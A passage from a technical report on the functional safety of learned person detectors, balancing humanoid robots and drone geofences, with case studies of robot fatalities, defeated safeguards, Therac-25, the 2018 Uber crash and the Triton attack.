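The sensor fault takes longest because the program waits 2 seconds to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the other computer has to protect them using its own working camera. Restarting a failed computer takes about 40 seconds, during which the other one works alone.

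These results support the claim that one computer can fail without disabling the function. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the function misses people, so the results do not show that it detects them.

Huang and colleagues also tried to recognise unusual objects and dangerous behaviour, using a more powerful computer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the average scores were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and the score for one set of objects was only 0.45. Neither result is close to good enough for a safety function. They do not claim full certification, but describe their design as a practical path towards Category 3 and PL d, which is fair for the hardware.

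### Can an assessor certify a learned detector?

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements for an assessor to check a detector against. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, stresses that the report is informative. For Class II, the report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" that developers have to derive for each application. Two competent assessors could therefore demand different evidence for the same camera. ISO/IEC also note that a few other standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems.

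Two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute also question the classification itself. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they reviewed a draft of the report and objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the machine is. A detector beside a weak robot and one beside a press could both be A1. They also pointed out that the classes depend on whether AI meets the existing standards, although those standards do not address AI. They valued the draft's account of AI's particular risks and thought it would be a better basis for the classes. The published version kept both scales, so their objections still apply.

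*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* criticises how the report describes the structure and behaviour of AI components, using adaptive control as its example. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025), written for a reliability conference in Turin, also examines the report. The claim in its title is justified if "standardization" means a text that an assessor can apply to a product today.

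ISO and IEC are working on such a text, a technical specification called TS 22440, in three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a registered project since May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, developers are meant to use it together with the existing functional safety standards.
- Part 2 contains guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains.
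- Part 3 contains examples. It has reached the committee draft stage, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

The specification covers the same three uses as TR 5469 and, according to BSI, will also address how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. It should give assessors a common set of questions, but the manufacturer must still provide the evidence that a particular network detects people reliably enough.

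Vendors are already building systems around learned detectors, and an assessor can examine such a system even without a standard. But at PL d, replacing the scanner with a camera requires evidence from millions of independent entries, and neither NVIDIA's guide nor the study by Huang and colleagues gives a miss rate. For the bin zone, the designer should therefore keep the scanner and use the camera only to slow or stop the arm.

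That arrangement could also produce the missing evidence. Each time the scanner detects an entry, the system can record whether the network also detected a person, and someone can review the cases where the two disagree. A manufacturer with 1,000 installations, each with 30 entries a day, would collect 7.4 million entries in about eight months. The entries would have to be varied enough to represent the next customer's factory, and the scanner could not reveal people that both devices missed. Retraining the network would restart the count, unless the manufacturer had kept the images and could run the new version on them.

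## What if stopping is not safe?

Whichever sensor detects the employee in the bin zone, the arm's safety function ends by cutting power to the motors while springs close the brakes. This works because the arm stands on a fixed base and its brakes can hold it. Without power, a robot that balances on two legs falls over and a drone drops out of the air. Both machines have to keep moving under control until they reach a safe state.

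### Why a balancing robot needs its motors

Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A rigid rod of that height, tipping over from a lean of 5 degrees, would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top would land at 7.3 metres per second. A real robot bends at the knees, so these figures are only a guide. Weisshardt, Fröhlich and Volpert, writing for the drive maker Synapticon in *POSITRON Whitepaper*, say that safe torque off turns a humanoid of more than 70 kilograms into a new hazard.

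A category 1 stop, which brakes the machine before removing power, helps only if the robot ends in a posture it can hold unpowered. A walking robot can't simply freeze, either. In the simplest model of balance, it comes to rest only if it puts a foot at or beyond this distance ahead of its present ankle:

**x + v × √(h / g)**

Here x is how far the centre of mass is ahead of the ankle, v is its forward speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration of gravity. With the centre of mass 1 metre up, directly over the ankle and moving at 1.0 metre per second, the distance is 0.32 metres. If the foot reaches only 0.12 metres ahead of the ankle, the robot has to take another step, and the floor where it steps has to be clear.

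Three fallbacks are common in designs and proposals, and each needs different equipment:

| Fallback | What has to work |
|---|---|
| Step away | Battery, leg drives, joint and balance sensors, balance software, and a sensor that finds free floor |
| Crouch or sit | The same, except for the search for free floor if the robot is already standing |
| Lean on a support | The same until the robot touches the support, then only the support and the joint brakes |

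An output transistor that fails open is a safe failure in the arm, but in a humanoid's knee it can start a fall. Switching off the outputs, the usual response to a detected fault, can also make the humanoid fall. Engineers call a system that has to keep working after a fault "fail-operational". Such a system generally needs spare capacity as well as tests.

If a humanoid had 30 joints and each failed once in 100,000 hours (an invented rate), a joint would fail about every 3,300 hours. If every failure caused a fall, and someone stood within reach 1 per cent of the time, falls would endanger people 3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, three times the upper limit for PL d. A fleet of 500 such robots, each working 20 hours a day, would have about three falls a day.

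A joint failure during the fallback adds less risk. If people triggered one crouch an hour and each took 1.5 seconds, such failures would add only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The designer therefore gains more by making the robot survive the loss of a joint than by making it crouch faster. Neura Robotics says it has prepared its 80-kilogram humanoid to do this. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Collapsing this way shortens the robot's reach, but its weight still falls on anyone right beside it.

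The software problem is harder. The arm can brake without the learned policy, so its monitor doesn't need to account for how the policy moves. A humanoid's fallback uses the same legs the robot works with, and often the same walking controller, which then becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a neural network, it raises the same problem of evidence as a learned person detector. The alternative is a Simplex design, with a simpler, verified balance controller as the fallback. It has to take over while one or two steps can still prevent a fall, so the monitor needs a reliable measurement of the robot's lean and speed.

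### How Agility protects people near Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety measure that could make the company's robot fall. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall when it lost contact with that controller. The next version carried its own safety controller, which steps in when the main control system makes a bad decision, and a category 1 stop that also works when communication fails.

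Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports a PL d rating for the functions of Digit's onboard controller. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. Neither account gives a rating for the balance software that the stop depends on. A buyer should ask for that rating, and ask whether the stop still works if the main computer has crashed.

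Agility did not consider these measures sufficient. Every Digit it deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but because of the barriers, those hours are weak evidence of how safe Digit is near people. Even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would establish only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That upper bound is 46 times the maximum rate PL d allows.

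Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers, using what it calls cooperative safety. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explains that this means people and robots share a space but don't handle the same object at the same time. Wise said in 2025 that no humanoid had reached that standard. She also said that safety methods from wheeled warehouse robots don't transfer easily to humanoids, because those robots stay safe by touching nothing and humanoids have to touch things to do their job.

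If someone comes too close to Digit 5, a separate safety controller makes the robot walk around the person, stand still or sit down. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. He would say only that it uses a few different types of vision-based sensors. AI algorithms running on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer help to interpret the sensor data, so Digit 5 too could fail to detect a person. Agility says the evidence should include measurements of how often such models fail and monitoring of them in use, but its account gives no miss rate.

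The robot also needs more room than the arm. Suppose it reacts in 0.1 seconds, takes 1.5 seconds to step to a halt and sit, and moves 0.6 metres in that time. A person walking towards it covers 2.56 metres in those 1.6 seconds. With the arm's allowances for reach and measurement errors, the separation distance is 3.47 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for the arm. If the designer also wants the person to be out of reach if Digit 5 falls while sitting down, the robot's height adds another 1.81 metres. In a narrow warehouse aisle, a person may not be able to pass at that distance, so the robot would have to sit down early or back away.

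Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant for stopping the robot by hand and systems that extend the robot's detection beyond its own sensors. Like any emergency stop, the pendant can only back up other safety measures.

Some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs, although the robot then can't climb stairs. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told Mint's reporter that the robot will not fall. Cobot also uses wheels. If such a robot stays upright without power at every reach and load, and its arms have brakes, the ordinary stop of cutting power is safe.

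### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers these machines at work. The reasons BSI gives for writing one are that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. It applies only in workplaces where the public is kept out or has restricted access. It excludes remotely driven robots, robots that people ride or wear, and anything that flies. A second part will cover how integrators install the covered robots.

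In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft at the start of consultation. After Digit 5's launch in September, TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still in committee review. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

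Agility expects to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, before the standard exists. Until the standard is available, assessors have to work from general ones. SGS-TÜV Saar, which sells such assessments, uses ISO 12100, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 and adds its own examination of instability and falls. A certificate issued during that time will show that the robot meets those general standards, but assessors may have set different requirements for falls.

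The people shaping the standard disagree about how much it should prescribe. The component maker Novanta, which belongs to the working group, argues in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the standard should set the safety outcome and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, wants bodies such as ASTM, where he is a director, to define how to measure stability, and ISO to define how a robot must behave when it loses stability. The two proposals fit together, because an outcome such as "the robot shall not fall on a person" needs an agreed test.

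In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT, which sells safety controls, argues that today's safety systems are too simple for humanoids and resort to full stops too readily. He proposes several levels of response, a site-wide controller that authorises the robot to enter an area, and zones that the robot recalculates from its speed, its centre of gravity and the floor's friction. The graded responses make sense, because a robot that slows early rarely needs a risky manoeuvre at the last moment. Relying on a network is harder to accept. The case of Digit's external controller shows what can happen when a link breaks, so the robot must be able to reach a safe posture without outside help.

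*Safety for Humanoid Robots* (Weißhardt, Fröhlich and Feher) proposes fall zones around the robot and active stabilisation that continues after a power loss. Continuing to stabilise the robot requires stored energy on board and a way to deliver it to the legs, so a battery and its wiring would become safety-related parts.

The strongest doubts come from *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* by Brandt, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells competing robot arms. He argues that a humanoid copies the human body's instability along with its abilities, that each extra joint adds ways to fail, and that some settings may require PL e. At that level, 30 joints sharing the whole PFH budget would each have to stay under 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. He puts a typical humanoid at around 200 independent movements, far above Bivans's "20+" or the "50+" in Synapticon's paper, but his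 argument holds at 30. He is right that an arm is easier to make safe when the job is moving parts from fixed bins to a conveyor. His argument is weaker for a building full of steps and narrow doorways, where an arm bolted to the floor can't do the work.

### How a geofence contains a drone

A drone's boundary monitor is usually a geofence, software that compares the drone's position with a permitted area. It works in five steps:

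1. A satellite receiver, often combined with motion sensors, estimates the drone's position and speed.
2. The software tests whether the position lies inside the permitted polygon and height limits. NASA's proofs for this test, described earlier, assume that the reported position is correct.
3. It adds a buffer for the distance the drone will cover before it can react.
4. If the drone enters the buffer, a contingency action follows, such as hovering, turning back or landing.
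5. If that fails, flight termination ends the flight, usually by stopping the motors or releasing a parachute.

European operators generally size these areas with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The drone normally stays inside the flight geography. If it leaves, it tries to recover within the surrounding contingency volume. The flight geography and contingency volume together form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground outside the operational volume where the drone may come down after flight termination.

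Suppose a quadcopter flies at a height of 60 metres with an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a tailwind of 5 metres per second, so its ground speed is 20 metres per second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and each response starts after half a second. These figures are invented, and the fall calculation ignores air resistance.

| Distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Assumed | 3 |
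| Delay before braking | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Braking | 20² / (2 × 4) | 50 |
| **Width of the contingency volume** | Sum | **63** |
| Position error at the outer edge | Assumed | 3 |
| Delay before the motors stop | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Fall from 60 metres, lasting 3.5 seconds | 20 × 3.5 | 70 |
| **Width of the ground risk buffer** | Sum | **83** |

The flight geography therefore has to end 146 metres from the nearest area the drone must not reach. Without wind, this distance would be 102 metres. SORA also has a simple rule that makes the ground buffer as wide as the flight height, but here that gives only 60 metres, so the designer should use the calculated value.

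A parachute softens the impact but can require a wider buffer, because the drone drifts with the wind as it descends. During a 12-second descent at 5 metres per second, a wind of 5 metres per second would carry the drone 60 metres, and a wind of 10 metres per second would carry it 120 metres. The buffer must also include the distance the drone travels before the parachute opens.

### Safeguard and the containment rules

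If the geofence is part of the autopilot, one software fault can both send the drone off course and disable the geofence. In 2016, Dill, Young and Hayhurst described NASA's Safeguard, a small onboard system that works independently of the autopilot and enforces rules set before the flight, such as areas to stay in, areas to stay out of, and height limits. They kept it to a small set of functions so that engineers could verify it. It is therefore similar to the arm's safety controller, except that it has to act early enough for the drone to come down inside the permitted area.

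European containment rules set two kinds of test, one for how often a drone may leave the operational volume and one for what a single fault may do. Version 2.0 of SORA had two levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Basic | No probable failure of the drone, or of a system supporting it, leads to flight outside the operational volume |
| Enhanced | The drone leaves the operational volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and no single failure takes it beyond the ground risk buffer |

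The enhanced level also requires developers to follow a recognised standard for any software or electronics whose errors could take the drone past the buffer. In 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a means of compliance for this level under the design requirement Light-UAS.2511. It accepts flight termination as a way to meet the requirement if the termination system is sufficiently independent of the flight controls. Version 2.5 of SORA, from 2024, kept both kinds of test but replaced the two levels with low, medium and high. The level depends on factors such as the drone's size and speed and the number of people in the surrounding area.

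One exit in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ an hour, is a higher rate than PL d allows, but the two figures measure different events. After a drone leaves the operational volume, the buffer and the termination system can still contain it. If termination failed once in 100 exits, independently of whatever caused them, the drone would escape the buffer once in a million hours, which is at the weak end of the PL d range.

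A false alarm is also more serious on the drone than on the arm, where it stops production for a few minutes. A termination system that stopped the motors without cause once in 1,000 hours would drop the drone ten times as often as the enhanced level allows it to leave its volume. The operator therefore needs to keep people out of the area under the flight as well as out of the buffer.

The two machines differ most in what their monitors can do as a last resort:

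| | Balancing robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| What must work after the violation | Battery, leg drives, balance sensors and software | For recovery, the motors and flight controls; for termination, the cut-off and any parachute |
| For how long | About 1.6 seconds in the example, until it sits | About 5 seconds to brake, or minutes to fly home; a cut-off needs to work only once |
| Required rating | Not settled; Digit's safety controller provides functions at PL d | At SORA 2.0's enhanced level, under 10⁻⁴ exits per flight hour and no escape from the buffer after a single failure |
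| When it may lose power | Seated, or with nobody within reach of a fall | Landed, or above ground that the operator keeps clear |

The last row shows why the drone's recovery software can be held to a lower standard of proof. The ground has been cleared, so a simple cut-off can take over if the software fails. A humanoid behind barriers can also fall back on a cut-off, because the barriers keep the space around it empty. Once Agility removes them, the balance software has to protect people instead, at whatever level the risk assessment requires.

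### When satellite positioning fails

The drone's cut-off is simple, but the monitor still has to detect when it is needed. Jamming, or a fault in a receiver shared by the autopilot and the geofence, can leave the autopilot unable to hold the drone's position and the geofence unable to detect that the drone has left its boundary. If that happened in one exit out of ten, the drone would escape the buffer about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. A second satellite receiver protects against a broken receiver but not against jamming, which affects both.

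A detected loss of position is easier to handle. A hovering drone that no longer knows its position can drift with the wind at 5 metres per second and cross the 63-metre contingency volume in less than 13 seconds. Landing from 60 metres at 3 metres per second takes 20 seconds, during which the drone can drift 100 metres. So the geofence needs a time limit after which it treats a missing position as a violation. The designer also has to check that the chosen response ends inside the ground buffer.

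Spoofing, in which false signals imitate those from satellites, is more dangerous because the position still looks valid. A drone could fly out of its area while the autopilot and the geofence both calculate that it is inside, and the time limit would never start. Safeguard's design therefore allows for complementary sources of position where satellite positioning isn't dependable enough. These could be ground radio beacons or a camera that tracks the terrain, provided the attacker or the weather can't disable them at the same time. When two sources differ by more than their combined error, the monitor can't determine which is wrong, so it has to treat both positions as possible and act on the one nearer the boundary.

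## How have safety functions failed in practice?

A Performance Level limits how often a safety function fails by itself, but not how often someone bypasses it, removes it from a design or forgets to specify it. The table sorts these causes of failure, using the arm beside the aisle as the example.

| Cause | How it could happen at the arm |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong specification | Nobody specified how a technician can safely free a jammed part |
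| Defeat by users | An employee bypasses the scanner because it stops production too often |
| Removal of an independent layer | A redesign replaces the safety controller with a check on the policy's computer |
| Deliberate attack | Someone moves the boundary over the network |
| Failure of a rated part | An output sticks on and the controller's tests miss it |

### Robot deaths and injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", checked the matches by hand and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 deaths (59 per cent) happened during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of those cases, 12 of which involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

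Ten records (24 per cent) mention a robot cell, cage or curtain. This is the study's closest measure of the share of deaths inside a guarded area, but a mention does not show where the victim stood or whether the guard worked. Layne treats both percentages as lower bounds because many descriptions are short.

The totals depend heavily on the method. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that an earlier count by NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Layne works, found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Anandan's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (2015) puts the number of fatal accidents in OSHA's reports from 1984 to 2013 at 27. The totals differ partly because official injury codes have had no separate category for robots, a gap that NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*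 also points out.

Non-fatal injuries are more common and more varied than fatal ones. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. They call for guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, but a scanner near the floor cannot detect hands.

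*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58 per cent, and most of the rest were falls or strains, such as a back injury from lifting a robot part. In at least 19 per cent of claims the robot had no power, so a function that stops the robot could not have prevented the injury.

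The Ohio data also leave the role of guards unclear. The robot was caged in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, but the descriptions of the other 590 are inconclusive. Caged robots could therefore account for anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent of the claims.

These three datasets are weak evidence about machines controlled by learned policies. They end in 2017, 2022 and 2020, and Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots.

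### Deaths during maintenance

In 1984 NIOSH investigated its first robot-related death. According to Layne, a worker entered the cell of an automated die-casting system without shutting it down, and the robot's arm struck the worker. OSHA's *Robotics* adds that the robot pinned the victim against a steel safety pole.

A newer investigation from Washington State describes a similar death outside a robot cell. A warehouse worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle started moving again and crushed the worker. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the state's labour department published safety recommendations for such forklifts.

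Layne describes two further investigations, published in 1999 and 2002. In one, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In the other, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. In all four cases, the robot still had power and nobody had properly shut it down and locked it out (secured the power switch so that no one else could turn it on).

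A higher PL would probably not have saved these workers. It makes an existing function more reliable, but they lacked a way to keep the machine still during the task. Better obstacle detection on the forklift, for instance, would have helped only if it also prevented a restart while someone was reaching into the vehicle.

The arm's specification could have the same gap, because its bin-zone function applies only in automatic mode. Even if that function were raised to PL e, a technician who switches to manual mode to free a jammed part would need other protection, such as lockout or a rated speed limit with an enabling switch.

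Missing requirements are common in software too. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) observed that most computer-related accidents came from requirements errors, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than coding errors.

### How often do people defeat safeguards?

German accident insurers have studied the bypassing of protective devices twice. The first study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV's summary, the experts estimated that protective devices were bypassed, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines.

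Later accounts sometimes give that figure as the share of safeguards defeated instead of the share of machines affected, and the two can differ greatly. If every machine had five safeguards and users had defeated one on 37 per cent of the machines, they would have defeated only about 7 per cent of the safeguards.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that users defeat safeguards temporarily on 17.2 per cent of machines and permanently on 10 per cent. More than half thought the problem had declined over the previous decade.

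Forty-five per cent of respondents said that users frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32 per cent for fixed guards and 15 per cent for protective devices such as light barriers. A scanner may therefore be a better choice than a gate where people need frequent access.

These figures are estimates by people who chose to take part, many of whom DGUV recruited through trade fairs, seminars and social media. DGUV also reports, inconsistently, that the 18.6 per cent of respondents who would tolerate defeating safeguards all came from small companies, although only 14 per cent of respondents worked in or for such companies. The survey is good evidence that defeating safeguards is widespread, but it only weakly supports any exact rate.

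Respondents most often linked the practice to troubleshooting (63 per cent), setup (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent). In these tasks people often need to watch the machine closely while it moves, which they can't do if a safeguard stops it. KAN adds that there is no safe way to do such work on many machines, including recent ones.

Managers also influence how often people defeat safeguards. In companies where managers tolerated it, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. These respondents were also twice as likely to report a resulting accident (37 per cent compared with 18 per cent). This does not prove that tolerance caused the accidents, since a respondent who knows about one problem may also know more about the other. Manufacturers can set a bad example too, as 21 per cent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own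 staff defeat a safeguard.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY*, a news item about the survey, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards. The survey's 16 questions don't cover the number of injuries, so that estimate needs another source.

A PL e scanner provides no protection while it is bypassed. Designers can address this by giving technicians a safe mode for clearing jams and by making the controller detect bypasses. Among respondents, 72 per cent favoured "intelligent" safeguards, including cameras that distinguish people from machinery. Such cameras could reduce unnecessary stops but would need the same evidence as any other learned person detector.

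### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner report that the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

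The Therac-25's software let several tasks use the same memory without properly coordinating them, so the outcome could depend on which task ran first. The fault occurred only if an operator acted within a very short period, which made it hard to find by testing. The Therac-20's software contained related faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out software errors. It gave no justification for its probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy. If that figure were per hour, it would be a hundred times lower than the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 band. An AECL manager later said that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even with no failures, that much use would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below one per 900 hours.

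After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed to have improved safety by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective and asked for a hardware interlock on its turntable. Leveson and Turner explain that the manufacturer, AECL, also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse, whatever the software does.

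A full assessment under IEC 61508, which did not yet exist, might have prevented the accidents. An assessor would have asked for the software specification and test plan, and an FDA reviewer noted an apparent lack of documentation on both. A stricter numerical target would not have helped, because AECL's figure already looked better than any SIL requires. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients even before anyone had found the faults. That is a strong reason to keep the arm's separate safety controller, even if a new policy checks the boundary well.

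The separate layer must also operate independently. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson warns that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A torque shut-off that only the policy's computer could trigger would have this weakness.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reported in Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), the driving system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but automatic emergency braking was disabled while the computer was driving.

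According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, Uber told investigators that disabling emergency braking while the car was under computer control reduced the potential for erratic behaviour. A human operator sat in the car, but Uber had not created a way to alert the operator to brake, according to MIT Technology Review.

The preliminary report did not address whether braking at that moment would have prevented the crash. Assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car would have lost at least 25 kilometres per hour before impact. A car travelling much faster than that would still have hit the pedestrian, but at a lower speed.

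NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency about the automation. NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

A higher SIL for the emergency braking would have made no difference, because the function was off. Uber did have to deal with sudden braking without cause, which can also injure people. But an operator who has watched the car drive itself for hours is a poor replacement for emergency braking, so Uber should have kept the function on until it had an equally dependable replacement, as designers do with muting.

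### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

In August 2017, hackers attacked a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware called Triton. Chemistry World reports that the malware tampered with critical safety mechanisms and that the plant went into a fail-safe shutdown. Satter writes for Reuters that the attack alarmed security researchers because the hackers appeared to be trying to cause physical damage by disabling the safety system.

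The US Treasury attributes the tools behind the attack to a Russian government research institute, which it sanctioned in October 2020 (RFE/RL, *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems*, 2020).

A higher SIL would not reliably have prevented this attack. The PFH calculation assumes that faults occur by chance, so it treats simultaneous faults in two channels as rare. An attacker who can change the program in one channel can probably change it in an identical second one. The common cause share for such an attack would be close to 100 per cent, not the 2 per cent in the arm's calculation. Protection requires security measures that keep attackers from changing the program or its parameters.

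Fail-safe design still limited the harm. The arm would benefit in the same way, because its controller stops it after a detected fault. A balancing robot might not benefit, because an attacker could make it fall by forcing its controller to shut down.

### How do broken parts compare with defeated ones?

The studies by Layne and by Suresh and colleagues do not record which safety functions a robot had, what PL those functions met or whether a rated part failed, so they cannot show how many injuries broken parts caused. The arm's figures do allow a rough comparison between broken parts and defeated safeguards.

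The bin-zone function has a PFH of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 such arms running continuously would have about four dangerous failures a year. Even if each fault stayed hidden for a year, only about four arms would be running with a broken function at any time. If users had permanently defeated the function on 10 per cent of the arms, as DGUV's respondents estimate for machines in general, 100 arms would be running without it.

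The 10 per cent covers every kind of safeguard, so users may defeat scanners less often. Even at 1 per cent, ten arms would have a defeated function. Raising the function to PL e would cut the number of broken functions from four to less than one but would not change the number of defeated ones. An owner whose employees already bypass scanners would almost certainly do better to invest in a safer way to clear jams.

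### Why accident records cannot give a failure rate

Nobody files an accident report when a scanner stops an arm in time. If people entered each arm's monitored zone 30 times a day, 1,000 arms would make about 11 million such stops a year. If the function failed once and the arm injured someone, the accident record would contain only that failure.

Similarly, the share of deaths that occurred during maintenance does not show how dangerous an hour of maintenance is, because nobody knows how many hours people spend on it. If maintenance made up 5 per cent of the time people spent near robots, Layne's figures would make an hour of it about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it made up half of that time, an hour of it would be only 1.4 times as deadly.

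Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Fewer covered workers or less reporting could also explain part of the fall.

A manufacturer can collect the missing data by having a second sensor record every entry into the protected zone and whether the arm stopped. This sensor should keep recording even when someone has bypassed the scanner, because otherwise the data would leave out the arms most likely to injure someone.
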